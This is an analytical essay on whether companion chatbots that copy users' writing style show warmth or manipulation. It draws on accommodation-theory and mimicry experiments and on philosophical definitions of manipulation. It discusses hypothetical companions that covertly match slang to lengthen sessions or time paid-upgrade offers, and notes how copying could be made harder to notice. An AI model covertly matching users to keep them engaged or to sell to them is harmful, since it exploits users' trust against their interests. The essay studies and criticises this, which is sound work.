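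A therapist's adaptation is acceptable largely because it serves what the client came for. The client has to talk openly to get help, which is easier with someone who sounds approachable. The therapist also has a professional duty to act in the client's interest, and must not use the client's trust to start a romance or sell them something. These limits apply to what the therapist does with the rapport, and don't require the therapist to announce each change in posture or vocabulary.

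A salesperson has no comparable duty to put the customer first. But customers know that a charming salesperson wants to sell them something, so they can take that into account. They also expect honesty about the goods, however friendly the pitch, and they can leave the shop.

Professional norms can also limit the adaptation itself. Trainers have strongly discouraged home-care assistants from talking down to older people, although Giles and colleagues report that some assistants did it anyway. A salesperson who fully adopted a customer's accent would probably offend them, even if every claim about the product were true.

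A companion chatbot doesn't quite fit either role. Users may confide in it as they would in a therapist, but the company that runs it can profit from keeping them subscribed and may have no duty to put their interests first. The commercial interest is also harder to keep in mind than in a shop. The Replika user who hated the chatbot's creators, for instance, saw the company's influence in only one of its replies. The comparison with professionals therefore supports style matching only where something limits how the company can use the resulting trust, or where users can see what the company wants.

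### From rapport to compliance

Convergence can also make people more willing to do what someone asks. Accommodation theorists expected this, reasoning that people feel some obligation to those they like. Buller and Aune (1988), in *The Effects of Vocalics and Nonverbal Sensitivity on Compliance*, applied the theory to requests for help and tested whether it could explain why the effect of a speaker's tone of voice depends on how well the listener can read voices.

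In a follow-up, *The effects of speech rate similarity on compliance*, listeners heard speech at nine rates, to establish which they preferred, and requests for help at four rates, from unacceptably slow to unacceptably fast. When a speaker's rate was similar to their own, listeners found the speaker warmer and more sociable and felt closer to them. Similar speed did not directly make listeners more likely to help, but those who felt closer to the speaker were more likely to agree.

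This is weaker than a finding that matching makes people agree to a request. The researchers varied how fast the speaker talked, but they could only measure how close the listener felt, and generous people may both warm to strangers and agree to help them. Still, it suggests that matching could influence people by making them feel close to someone who then asks for something.

Kulesza and colleagues, whose study Wicher and colleagues review, found a more direct effect in a cosmetics shop. A researcher posing as a salesperson copied some customers' movements, stayed still with others, and made opposite movements with the rest. Customers spent more and rated the service more highly when the salesperson copied them.

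This evidence supports the rapport view's claim that people respond well to matching, but it also shows why a company might want a chatbot to do it. A companion that seems close to its user is more likely to succeed when it suggests a paid upgrade or asks them to stay a little longer.

Defenders can reply that influence alone is not manipulation. A patient may take their medicine because a friendly doctor explained it in plain words, and nobody would call that manipulation. People generally do more for those they like, and friendship could not exist without that kind of influence. If a companion chatbot falsely tells a lonely user that a subscription will cure their loneliness, the wrong is in the lie, which would be just as wrong if the chatbot did not copy the user's style.

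This reply works well when the wrong is separate from the style, but less well when the style itself changes the user's decision. Suppose a companion truthfully writes "u could get the paid plan n then we could do voice calls". The user would have ignored the same offer in a company's usual prose, but accepts because it sounds like a suggestion from a friend. A human friend might have said the same thing in the same words, but would not usually earn money from the upgrade, and the user may not know that the companion picked up this way of writing from them. Whether this is manipulation depends on how much the motive and the secrecy matter, and pointing out that people also match each other's style does not settle that.

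## The view that perceived intent separates warmth from manipulation

A friend and a companion chatbot might both start writing "ngl" after the person they are messaging does, and their messages might be identical. On the perceived-intent view, whether the change is warmth or manipulation depends on why that person thinks it happened. The chatbot's new style is warmth if the person thinks it is trying to get closer to them, and manipulation if they think it is trying to sell them something.

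Most of the evidence for this view comes from accommodation theory, although the theory itself does not go this far because it has no definition of manipulation. One of its main principles, as set out in the handbook that Giles edited, is that accommodation makes people feel closer to the speaker and think better of them, depending on "the intentions and motives believed to underlie a speaker's communication". The prediction rests on what the listener believes about the speaker's motives, so it holds even if the listener is wrong.

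### Effort, choice and pressure

Accommodation theorists first tested this in Montreal, where convergence is easy to observe because a bilingual speaker has to choose between French and English. Giles, Don Taylor and Richard Bourhis reported the first experiment in *Towards a theory of interpersonal accommodation through language* (1973). They expected that the more effort a speaker seemed to make to converge, the more listeners would like him and converge in return.

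Researchers played a recording to 80 English Canadians who also spoke French. In it, a French Canadian student described a simple harbour scene, which the listeners had to draw. The experimenter started the tape slightly too early, as if by mistake, so the listeners overheard the speaker learn that his listener would be bilingual, ask which language to use, and be told that he could choose. Giles explains that this was meant to ensure that listeners saw the choice of language as the speaker's own.

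The same man made four versions of the recording. One group heard him describe the scene in French and another in a mixture of French and English. A third group heard fluent English with a French Canadian accent, and the last heard English with long pauses and a few grammatical mistakes.

Listeners who heard the halting English thought the speaker more considerate, and more concerned to bridge the gap between the two communities, than the other groups did. More of them also used French when they recorded a description of another picture for him. Giles and his colleagues counted 14 kinds of convergence in the replies. Some people gave the whole description in French, some only said hello and goodbye in French, and some spoke English but promised to go slowly. Most of those who had heard only French replied in English without expressing regret.

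The fluent English was closer to how these listeners spoke, so they seem to have been rewarding the attempt more than the result. The replies in French are harder to interpret, because someone who hears a man struggling in English may switch to French just to help him understand. The ratings of how considerate the speaker was don't have this problem.

In ordinary life, people seldom overhear a speaker deciding which language to use, so they have to guess the reason for the choice. To explain how they guess, Giles drew on research into how people account for each other's behaviour. The psychologist Fritz Heider had used the example of someone rowing across a stream, where an onlooker's opinion of the rower depends on how well he seems able to row, how hard he is trying, and the wind and current. Giles suggested that listeners similarly weigh a speaker's ability, effort and outside pressures.

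*Attribution Processes and Interpersonal Accommodation in a Bilingual Setting* (Simard, Taylor and Giles, 1976) tested this with the roles reversed. French Canadians listened to English Canadians who spoke either French or English. Some listeners knew nothing about the speaker's language skills, some learned that the speaker was under pressure to use one language or the other, and some knew that the speaker could speak French.

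Listeners' reactions to convergence depended on why they thought the speaker had converged. According to Giles, those who attributed it to a wish to break down cultural barriers responded very favourably, while those who attributed it to pressure responded less warmly. Listeners were also less critical of a speaker who stuck to English if they attributed this to pressure rather than a lack of effort.

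An American friend of Giles's had a similar experience at petrol stations in Montreal. When his car had American plates, the French-speaking attendants thought he was a visitor and didn't mind that he spoke no French. After a few months he had to fit Quebec plates. The attendants then thought he was an English Canadian and took his English as an insult, although he spoke just as he had before.

These results fit the view well, because listeners' reactions changed with what they believed about the speaker. But the results don't concern exploitation. The motive listeners liked less in the 1976 experiment was pressure from someone else, and a person who speaks French under pressure may want nothing from the listener. Such a speaker is closer to a chatbot instructed by its system prompt to match the user's tone than to a salesperson who puts on an accent.

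### Overaccommodation

Listeners can also object to the amount of adjustment. Giles and Smith, whose listeners felt patronised by too close a match, suggested that people tolerate different amounts of convergence and dislike any shift beyond their own limit. If so, no single amount of style matching will suit everybody. The retrained model that overshot in Singlish would probably have gone too far for most users.

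Overaccommodation can involve divergence, and the best-studied kind often does. For example, an older person asks a question in an ordinary voice and gets a loud, slow, sing-song answer in very simple words. The answer diverges from how the older person spoke, but it is overaccommodation because the person answering has adjusted to a need the listener doesn't have, often because of a stereotype about old people.

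Giles and colleagues describe research by Caporael and others on nurses who used baby talk with some groups of older people in institutions, regardless of their abilities. Residents who could manage for themselves found it demeaning and irritating, while others who were far less capable found it nurturing.

The known difference between the groups was in their abilities, so their reactions don't establish that the first group heard contempt and the second heard care. A capable resident may resent baby talk while fully believing that the nurse means well. The chapter on nonaccommodation in Giles's handbook says that some younger adults use patronising talk to control an older person who depends on them, while others are trying to be friendly or helpful. According to the chapter, research has yet to establish when listeners hear control and when they hear care.

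Patronising speakers often don't find out how they come across, because many older people let the remark pass, which makes them seem warm to others. Objecting makes them seem more competent but often less likable, although a joke can sometimes make the point without making them less likable. A user who dislikes a chatbot's slang can complain without worrying about seeming rude, but many may still ignore it, and the company would then not know that the slang bothered them.

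Picking up someone's slang is downward convergence, which people can take in very different ways. Giles and Tania Ogay (2007), in a textbook chapter on the theory, imagine a professor who switches to colloquial language with students. The students may find this suspicious or condescending. They also describe Emperor Hirohito of Japan, who had never addressed his subjects before the end of the Pacific War. After the defeat he toured the countryside, and for eight years he spoke in a gentle, informal style instead of the formal, distant one people expected. He often seemed to overdo it, but the public overwhelmingly approved and took his style as a sign of comradeship and shared hardship. His informality also had a practical purpose, because he was trying to rally people to rebuild the country.

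Jessica Gasiorek and Giles studied inferred motive more directly. Their 2012 study, which the handbook chapter summarises, was about communication that people felt the speaker had adjusted badly. The motives people inferred predicted what they thought of the speaker and of the communication. They were less critical if they saw an accident or a clumsy attempt to help than if they thought the speaker wanted to hurt them or show superiority. In 2015 Gasiorek and Giles suggested that people also judge the same behaviour to be less well adjusted when they see a worse motive behind it.

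A link of this kind could run the other way, since people may think badly of a speaker's motives because the conversation annoyed them. In another study, Gasiorek had people recall a conversation that had gone badly and asked some of them to take the other person's point of view. Those people rated the communication as better adjusted than the others did. This suggests that a more generous reading can change how people judge the same conversation, although taking someone's point of view may change more than how people see that person's motives. This is only one study, as noted in the handbook chapter.

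Most of the incidents in this research were failures to adjust enough, including 90% of those that college students reported in the 2012 study. Talking too fast for a language learner to follow would be an example. A companion chatbot that copies its user's writing very closely has the opposite problem of adjusting too much.

### Deliberate and unnoticed copying

One experiment tested what happens when people believe someone is copying them on purpose. Each of its 60 participants had a partner who mirrored their nonverbal behaviour. The researcher led some to believe the mirroring was deliberate and others to believe it was unintentional, and let the rest draw their own conclusions.

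Participants left to decide for themselves thought the mirroring was somewhat intentional, but they still found the partner more competent and attractive, and the behaviour more sincere and less exaggerated, than those told it was deliberate. On some measures they were also more positive than those who believed it was unintentional. Participants who saw the mirroring as intentional were more likely to take it as a sign that the partner was uninterested in them or unlike them. A vague sense that the mirroring was intentional therefore seems to have done little harm to impressions of the partner, while an explicit suggestion did more. This would matter to a developer deciding whether to tell users that a chatbot matches their style.

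People can infer a motive for copying only if they notice the copying. In *Digital Chameleons* (2005), Jeremy Bailenson and Nick Yee had people in virtual reality listen to an argument from a computer-controlled character. The character repeated some listeners' head movements after a four-second delay, while for the rest it used movements recorded from another participant. The listeners it copied found it more persuasive and rated its traits more favourably.

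A program had produced these impressions by replaying head movements. The British Psychological Society reported that the researchers thought such copying could be used to manipulate people in virtual reality, chat rooms and video games, and that designers could make it as subtle or as obvious as they liked. But the effect may not be dependable. Other studies with virtual characters have had mixed results, and Hale and Hamilton (2016), in a review of research on being copied, say that effects such as liking are fragile and vary with the context and the person.

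*Detecting digital chameleons* (Bailenson, Yee and colleagues, 2008) tested how well people detect this kind of copying. In the first experiment, pairs of people took a very simple version of the Turing test, in which they had to tell the other person from a computer using only movement along one dimension. When the computer copied their movements, they did significantly worse than chance. They must often have mistaken the computer for the person because it moved as they did.

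In a second experiment, the computer character copied people's head movements in three ways. Participants were more likely to notice the copying when the character moved like a mirror image than when it moved in the same direction as they did or moved its head around a different axis. A designer could therefore copy users in a way that fewer of them would notice. The nearest equivalent in writing may be to match a user's function words, which people tend to overlook, without copying abbreviations such as "ngl".

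Copying between people can also go unnoticed, and it doesn't always come from those who feel most friendly. In *Characterising the Linguistic Chameleon*, Muir, Joinson and colleagues (2016) set up a session of business pitches. Twelve participants were workers, and each pitched ideas to all twelve judges, who could raise the workers' pay. This produced 144 five-minute conversations. Another 16 people discussed ideas as equals.

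Muir and colleagues compared how often each person used function words in a conversation with that person's usual rates, to see whether each speaker moved towards the other's style. Workers converged in 39% of their conversations and judges in 24%. On average, though, every group moved slightly away from its partners' style, so a person who "accommodated more" in this experiment had often only diverged less.

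Muir and colleagues had also given everyone personality tests. Among people who scored high on Machiavellianism, a tendency to exploit others, workers accommodated more than judges, but role made no difference among low scorers. The pattern was the same for self-monitoring, the motivation and ability to control the image one presents. This fits the idea that strategic people converge when they have something to gain. But people who scored high on impression management, another measure of concern with how one comes across, accommodated less. None of these patterns is secure, because there were only twelve people in each role.

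The ratings after each conversation are more relevant to perceived intent. Judges felt they had clicked more with workers who accommodated more, and found those workers more socially attractive. But the workers who accommodated more felt less similar to the judge and felt they had clicked less, although the result for clicking was only just statistically significant.

Muir and colleagues suggest that the workers were either trying to repair a conversation that felt flat or accommodating reluctantly because their pay depended on it. Neither explanation would make the matching a conscious ploy, since people can't easily control their function words. Even so, judges felt the most rapport with the workers who felt the least rapport themselves.

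### The missing experiment

Hardly any of this research tests whether people stop responding warmly to convergence once they take it for exploitation, which is the claim the view most depends on. The studies of inferred motive in Giles's handbook mostly cover failures to adjust, such as talking down to someone, leaving out information or refusing to switch languages. The bad motives in them are mainly hostility, a sense of superiority and a lack of effort. The handbook's chapter on accommodation strategies has only one sentence on speakers who accommodate in order to exploit someone.

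Researchers studying convergence that benefits the speaker have tended to measure the benefit, but they cannot tell from it what the listener thought the speaker intended. Muir and colleagues cite an experiment in which waitresses earned bigger tips by copying what customers said. The handbook cites a study by Romero and colleagues, in which candidates in US presidential debates did better in the polls when they matched their opponents' style.

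Some other work is more relevant to perceived intent. Preston observed in 1981 that native speakers often distrust foreigners who speak the language just as natives do, and see this as controlling. The convergence itself arouses suspicion, though it is unclear what people suspect. *The submissive chameleon* concerns what onlookers infer when they watch one person copy another, but a chatbot's user is the person being copied, not an onlooker. Research on ingratiation deals with ulterior motives more directly, but it usually covers flattery, favours and pretended agreement. In a chatbot, flattery and pretended agreement would be closer to sycophancy than to style matching.

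People who suspect a speaker of exploiting them do not necessarily like the speaker less. Customers can know what a salesperson's charm is for and still enjoy it. Someone who had mistaken the charm for friendship might even feel more betrayed than someone who had expected a sales pitch from the start.

An experiment could settle much of this by giving people the same messages from a speaker who gradually adopts their style. Some would be told that the speaker hoped to make friends, some that the speaker earned a commission, and some nothing. Other groups would get the same three versions with a speaker who didn't adopt their style, since a commission might put people off whatever the style. If the commission put people off more when the speaker adopted their style, they would be reacting to the apparent purpose of the copying and not just to a salesperson.

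### Feeling manipulated and being manipulated

Even if that experiment supported the view, the main objection would remain. Accommodation theory predicts how listeners will receive an adjustment. If the motive they perceive also determines whether the adjustment is manipulative, then a ploy that nobody detects counts as warmth.

Giles mentions a famous English politician who would switch from his Rolls-Royce to a Mini before he entered his constituency. Voters who saw only the Mini might have thought he lived much as they did. On the perceived-intent view, he would then have been no more manipulative than a neighbour who owned only a Mini. If a voter had later spotted the Rolls-Royce parked outside the town, he would have become manipulative at that moment, without doing anything new.

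Copying can also be too well hidden for people to wonder about the motive. Bailenson and Yee (2007), in *Virtual Interpersonal Touch and Digital Chameleons*, had pairs of people shake hands through a joystick that recorded their movements and played them back. One person in each pair received their own handshake and believed it was the other person's. They could form an opinion of their partner without knowing that they were being copied.

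If manipulation depended on what users perceived, companies would have an incentive to make their copying harder to notice. Suppose a company has its companion copy users' slang to sell more upgrades, and some users notice and complain. The company could stop copying, or it could switch to copying features of their writing that users don't notice. On this view, either change would end the manipulation, and the second would let the company keep the extra sales.

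The view also leads to wrong judgments about innocent people. Giles's handbook describes hotel staff in Singapore who tried to impress guests by speaking what they considered educated English. Some guests were irritated or confused, and some thought the staff were cold and standoffish. People are also quicker to see bad motives in members of other groups than in members of their own. Under this view, a speaker could therefore become manipulative because of a listener's prejudice.

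Patronising talk may also harm people who find it warm. The handbook chapter describes two models of how such talk affects older people. In both, the talk implies that the listener is incompetent and leaves them few chances to show otherwise. Someone who hears it often enough may start to believe they are incompetent and so become more dependent. This could also happen to a frail resident who finds baby talk caring, and they would have less reason to object.

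A defender of the view might say that the relevant motive is the one a user would infer if they knew all the facts. This gives the right answer about the politician, since voters who knew about the Rolls-Royce would see what he was doing. But then his purpose and methods determine whether he is manipulating them, and the voters would only be recognizing it. The defender would have adopted a different view, closer to that of philosophers who hold that influence can be manipulative whatever its target feels. Perceived intent can therefore explain when people feel manipulated, but it is not enough to establish whether they are being manipulated.

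The best reply is that people's sense of a speaker's motive can be useful without being infallible, as long as it responds to real signs often enough. There is some evidence that it does. Lakin and Chartrand, in *Using nonconscious behavioral mimicry to create affiliation and rapport* (2003), found that people who had the goal of getting on with someone copied them more without realising it, and that people who had just tried and failed to connect with someone also copied more. Someone who takes copying as a sign of friendliness is therefore often right.

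People in the same community also tend to agree about what an adjustment means. Burgoon and Newton's social meaning model predicts this agreement, and *Relational message interpretations of nonverbal matching behavior* applies the model to the matching of gestures and other nonverbal behavior. The agreement makes perceptions less arbitrary than the objection suggests, but it doesn't make them accurate, since all the politician's voters could have agreed about what the Mini meant and still been wrong.

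People may judge a speaker's intent better over time, because they have more evidence. In *The Effects of Accumulated Underaccommodation on Perceptions of Underaccommodative Communication and Speakers*, 179 people completed three map tasks using directions that left out information they needed. As the omissions accumulated, they inferred less positive motives for the speaker's communication. Similarly, someone who used a companion chatbot for months might notice that its warmest messages tended to come just before an offer. But the researchers had left the information out on purpose, so the participants were growing suspicious of a speaker who needn't have meant any harm.

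How far the reply succeeds depends on whether the speaker has a reason to fake the signs. Suppose that 95 out of 100 people who converge on a stranger want to get on with them. Someone who trusts all 100 will be right 95 times but wrong about all five who are trying to exploit them. The proportion of sincere people will be lower where convergence is rewarded, as it was for the workers who pitched to judges. A companion's user also deals with the same company repeatedly, so it helps them little that most people who converge are sincere. If users suspect a companion's motives, that is a good reason to look into what the company is doing, but feeling only warmth is much weaker evidence of good motives, because a successful ploy would feel the same.

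## The view that hidden influence is manipulation whatever the user feels

If a successful ploy feels like warmth, manipulation can't be defined by the user's feelings. Several philosophers define it by what the influencer does, so on their accounts a company could manipulate a user who feels only affection for its chatbot. They agree that manipulating people differs from giving them good reasons, but disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, and so about which kinds of style matching count as manipulation.

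### How philosophers define manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) call manipulation "hidden influence" in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, the most influential account in debates about technology. In their full definition, a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Some weaknesses are common to most people, such as the tendency to go along with what others have chosen, and others are personal, such as a particular fear or hope.

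An influence is covert in their sense if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. Suppose an app plainly explained its style matching in a notice that a user never read. The user would be unaware of the matching but could easily find out about it, so the matching would not be covert.

Susser and colleagues think manipulation always does some harm, because it leads people to act for reasons that aren't really their own. If someone secretly steers a friend into eating better and exercising, the friend becomes healthier but can't understand his own behaviour. Susser and colleagues accept that a large enough benefit can outweigh this harm. Klenk and Hancock (2019) reply in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who says that a technology reduces autonomy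 needs evidence that it does.

Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) starts from the idea that to manipulate someone is to lead them astray. People want their beliefs to be true, their desires to fit what they think they have most reason to do, their emotions to suit the situation, and their attention to be on what is relevant. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these ideals. In one of Noggle's examples, Jill is worried that her employer may lay people off. While she and her partner Jack are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, he reminds her of the layoffs because she will be easier to bully when anxious. Jack may be telling the truth, but he is using a fear that has nothing to do with the holidays.

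Noggle judges influence by what the influencer thinks the ideals are. He compares this to lying, since a person who says something false but believes it isn't a liar. Likewise, someone who describes starving children in vivid detail isn't manipulating his listener if he wants her to feel only as much sympathy as he thinks the children deserve. Noggle says the same of an advertiser who sincerely believes in an emotional advert, though he wonders whether any such advertisers exist.

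In *(Online) Manipulation*, Michael Klenk argues that a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it shows them any reasons they have for doing so. The test is whether the manipulator would have chosen the same method even if it revealed no reasons. Klenk's example is notifications from the meditation app Headspace, which are manipulative if the designers send them to increase use of the app no matter what, but not if the designers chose them because they show users why they might want to meditate.

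Klenk first called this kind of influence "careless". He now calls it "indifferent" because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, the earlier word made manipulators sound lazy, when many plan with great care. His definition covers a lot of ordinary behaviour, including much of what shops do to sell things and what parents do to get small children to behave. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is wrong by definition. Noggle, by contrast, considers every manipulative act blameworthy.

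### Signs of manipulation by an AI system

These definitions work best when a person is doing the manipulating. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask how an AI system might manipulate people without its designers intending it. They don't settle on a definition, but they identify four things a definition might include: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

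A system has an incentive to influence its users if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. Researchers can look for such an incentive by drawing a diagram of causes and effects and checking whether any path from the system's actions to its reward runs through the user. For example, a companion chatbot that copies a user's slang might make the user feel closer to it, which could lead to longer sessions and a higher reward. A system with this incentive may still not manipulate users, because it may never learn to act on it. An untrained system could also, in principle, behave manipulatively by chance without having the incentive.

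Carroll and colleagues define intent as a system behaving as if it were working out how its actions will affect some objective. They don't claim that the system has a mind, and they still hold its designers responsible. One way to test for intent would be to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts in a way that maintains its influence. For example, if some users began to stay longer when the companion wrote formally, the test would be whether it started writing formally to them.

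Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They argue that a system is persuading people if they know about its influence and agree to it, and coercing them if they know about it but don't agree. But covertness is hard to measure, partly because asking people whether they noticed an influence can prompt them to say they did.

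Harm is difficult for a different reason. Carroll and colleagues discuss one definition under which an action harms people if they would have been better off overall without it. Applying this to a companion chatbot means working out how a lonely user would otherwise have spent the evening and judging which evening would have been better for them. People may disagree about that judgement even when they have all the facts.

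### Three companions

Three hypothetical companion chatbots all end up writing to a user in the user's own lower-case slang. In each case, nobody tells the user about the matching, and the user doesn't notice it. The example also assumes that the matching makes the user feel closer to the companion, which later evidence may or may not support.

The by-product companion copies slang only because of how its model was trained, and nobody at the company knows that it does. The session companion copies slang because the company found that copying users' style made sessions longer and tuned the companion to do it more. The upgrade companion normally writes in standard English but switches to the user's style just before it offers a paid upgrade.

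| Is the matching manipulative? | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Leading astray (Noggle) | Indifference to reasons (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By-product companion | No | No | No, unless a training process can count as indifferent |
| Session companion | Yes, if it exploits a weakness in how users decide when to stop | Only if the company thinks users should stop sooner | Yes |
| Upgrade companion | Yes | Yes, unless the company sincerely thinks closeness should influence the decision | Yes |

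The by-product companion does not count as manipulative under any of the three definitions, because each requires someone to be trying to influence the user. If it learned to match users' writing by predicting text, no user's feelings affected the reward. But if it learned this through training on users' ratings, the model had an incentive to win users over, even if nobody at the company realised. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system rewarded for approval has an incentive to get it by any means available.

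Philosophers disagree about whether influence that nobody chose can be manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (*Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, 2018, revised 2026) discusses an algorithm that tests versions of an app and keeps those that make people do more of what the company wants. Nobody chooses the versions, but we might call some of them manipulative if a person had chosen them. One option is to extend Klenk's account and say that the algorithm manipulates people if it operates without regard to their reasons. Another is to blame designers who didn't take enough care, which fits the philosopher Marcia Baron's view that a manipulator need only want a result and be reckless about how to get it.

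The company may also stop being innocent if it notices that conversations with copied slang last longer and keeps the copying for that reason. The by-product companion would then be much like the session companion, even though its messages have not changed.

The three accounts differ most clearly on the session companion. On Klenk's account, it is manipulative because the company chose matching users' writing style to lengthen sessions, and would have done so whether or not the matching gave users any reason to keep talking.

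Susser and colleagues hold that the matching must also exploit a weakness to count as manipulation. They describe how Uber played on drivers' wish to reach an earnings goal by telling them how close they were when they tried to log off. A user who means to go to bed but keeps chatting because the companion has become so easy to talk to is in a similar position. However, someone who stays up because the conversation has become more enjoyable may be making a good decision. It therefore matters whether the matching improves the conversation or just makes it harder to stop, and a rise in average session length doesn't show which.

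On Noggle's account, whether a companion chatbot's design is manipulative depends on what the company believes. Staff who sincerely think that longer conversations are good for users aren't manipulating anyone, even if they are wrong, but staff who think that users ought to log off are manipulating them by deliberately tempting them to stay. Two companies could release identical companions, and only the more cynical one would be manipulating its users. Noggle accepts results like this because people can be sincere and still deserve criticism for something else, such as selfishness. The account is hard to apply to a company, though, because its staff may disagree and the company has good reason not to record cynical views.

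The three accounts come closest to agreeing about the upgrade companion, because the timing leaves little doubt about its purpose. Susser and colleagues give the example of a psychiatrist whose adverts appear to people who may be depressed, at the times of day when they are likely to feel worst. Those people can see the advert but not why it appeared then. Similarly, the user can see the offer but doesn't know why the companion has suddenly started to sound like a friend.

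On Noggle's account, the feeling of closeness, like Jill's anxiety, makes something irrelevant weigh too heavily in a decision. The company could avoid the charge of manipulation only if it sincerely believed that closeness was a good reason to buy, or that users needed an emotional push to see how good the upgrade was. Noggle also argues that genuine friendship requires giving up manipulation, so friends implicitly agree not to manipulate each other. A company that sells its companion as a friend invites users to rely on that agreement.

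### Unnoticed matching between people

Defenders of the rapport view object that friends also match each other's style covertly, so if every hidden influence were manipulative, friends would be manipulating each other in almost every conversation.

The objection works against the phrase "hidden influence" but not against the full definition. A friend who unknowingly picks up "ngl" doesn't intend to influence anyone's decisions. Klenk gives an even simpler example of harmless, unnoticed influence, in which a nurse assists at an operation. The patient may not attend to what the nurse is doing, but the nurse isn't hiding anything. Covert influence is therefore not always manipulation. But anyone who excuses the friend because the influence was unintended has to excuse the by-product companion as well.

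Deliberate matching between people is harder to deal with. Someone on a first date might copy a few of the other person's phrases to be liked, and would be embarrassed to admit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about dressing up for a date or an interview. The clothes are a poor guide to what the person is like on other days, but hardly anyone objects. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen counts many small influences of this sort as manipulation, including those that calm someone's insecurities, and concludes that manipulation isn't typically bad. If it's acceptable for a person to match someone on purpose and keep quiet about it, critics of the session companion have to explain what its company does differently.

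One difference is that a company can find out what matching does, while the person on the date is guessing. It can turn matching on for half its users, compare their session lengths and purchases with everyone else's, and keep adjusting until it knows what works on which kind of user.

The company might answer that a companion has to write in some style, and that any style will affect users somehow. Defenders of nudges, subtle changes in how choices are presented, have made the same argument. The encyclopedia gives a counterexample in which passengers on a crowded subway car can't help bumping into each other. Jones takes advantage of this to bump a rival for a job out of the door, making him late for his interview. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse what Jones did. Similarly, a companion's need for a style doesn't justify choosing whichever one sells the most upgrades.

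Users have no good way to find out whether a companion is copying them. They see only the replies they get, not the ones they would have got if they had written differently. A person who suspects a friend of copying them can ask, or listen to how the friend talks to other people. A user can ask a companion too, but its answer may be wrong, because the model may have no information about why it writes as it does. The gap between what the company and the user know is smaller when the company hasn't run any tests. Carroll and colleagues note that even designers don't fully understand what their systems are doing, so the company may know little more than the user.

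The strongest reply is that the purpose of the matching matters. In 1980 the political theorist Robert Goodin proposed that an influence is manipulative if it is deceptive and goes against what the person would want. Two people on a date usually both want the evening to go well, so a little unannounced matching helps them both. If a company uses matching to make sessions longer, a user who has to get up at six probably doesn't share that goal.

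A company could check this by asking its users how much time they want to spend with the companion. Carroll and colleagues suggest that social media platforms could ask people this about the next month and take the answer into account. If a companion's users said 30 minutes a day, and matching their writing style raised their average from 30 minutes to 50, the company would know it was working against their stated wishes. Some users might later say they were glad of the extra time, but others might approve only because they had got used to it, so later approval would not settle the matter.

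This reply is hard to reconcile with the view of Susser and colleagues that hidden influence harms people even when it helps them reach their own goals. If purpose matters as much as Goodin's test implies, secretly matching a user's style to help them keep a promise to call their sister would be fine, or at least much less bad than doing it to sell them an upgrade. Defenders of the hidden-influence view should probably concede this, but they could still say that secrecy matters because it prevents users from objecting to a purpose they dislike.

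They could also deny that chatbots and people should meet the same standard. Christian Tarsney's *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* argues for stricter standards against manipulation for AI-generated content than for people, given the concern that language models could manipulate on an unprecedented scale. Someone who copies a date's phrases affects one person, but a company that changes how its companion writes can affect all its users at once. Even a small effect on each user could then add up to a great deal of lost sleep or money.

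### Influence that people can see

Others object that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. Klenk borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is too dangerous and keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels so guilty that she cancels. Her father was open about what he wanted and how he was trying to get it, but many people would say he manipulated her. Nagging and peer pressure are often just as open.

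Another of Klenk's examples is closer to a companion chatbot. Zaire is an expert in online advertising who has no plans to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows why and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision. Similarly, a user might know that a companion copies her slang to sell upgrades, and still find the companion harder to refuse than a pop-up window.

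Susser and colleagues suspect that most cases of open manipulation are failed attempts at hidden manipulation. Once people know that someone is trying to influence them, they argue, they can take that into account like anything else. This is plausible for a customer who sees through a salesperson's flattery, but it doesn't hold for Zaire, who knows about the influence and can't stop it from working. Susser and colleagues say that a warning isn't enough, because people also need to know who is manipulating them, how and why, but Zaire knows all of that too.

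A defender could say that nobody has manipulated Zaire and that she is just giving weight to a bad reason. But then a company could stop manipulating its most susceptible users by telling them what it was doing, even if they kept buying as many upgrades as before.

Noggle's more recent account, from 2025, explains these cases better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it defines manipulation as influence that works by getting people to make a mistake, which may be a false belief, an unsuitable emotion, or acting against their own better judgment. A user might decide to log off at eleven, notice the companion becoming more and more like her, and still stay until one. She has then acted against her better judgment, even though she saw what was happening, so the influence still counts as manipulation. Whether pressure generally works this way is still disputed.

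Klenk's further objection doesn't depend on intuitions about such cases. If influence must be hidden to count as manipulation, a user can end the manipulation by noticing it. Suppose a company gives two users the same companion, tuned for the same purpose, and only one of them spots the borrowed slang. The company would have manipulated one user and not the other, although it treated them identically. The perceived-intent view had a similar problem, because it implied that the politician who hid his Rolls-Royce became manipulative when a voter spotted it, whereas the hidden-influence view implies that he stopped being manipulative then.

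Klenk also sees a practical danger. If users can prevent manipulation by staying alert, it may be easier to tell them to be more careful than to make companies change their products.

The natural answer is to separate trying to manipulate someone from succeeding. Susser and colleagues say that people who keep trying to influence others covertly are manipulative, but succeed only if their target is unaware of the influence. The company in the example tried to manipulate both users and succeeded with one. Klenk thinks this distinction gives up too much of the original view, but it blames the company however observant its users are. It is less useful when a company has never mentioned the matching but hasn't tried to hide it.

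This view also leaves open what has to be hidden. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks whether it is the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or the way the message was produced. Users of a companion may know about some of these and not others. Most know that a program writes the messages, and some will notice that it has picked up their slang, but few would guess that the company had tuned it to lengthen their sessions. A notice saying that the companion "adapts to your style so that chats feel natural" would disclose the copying but not its purpose.

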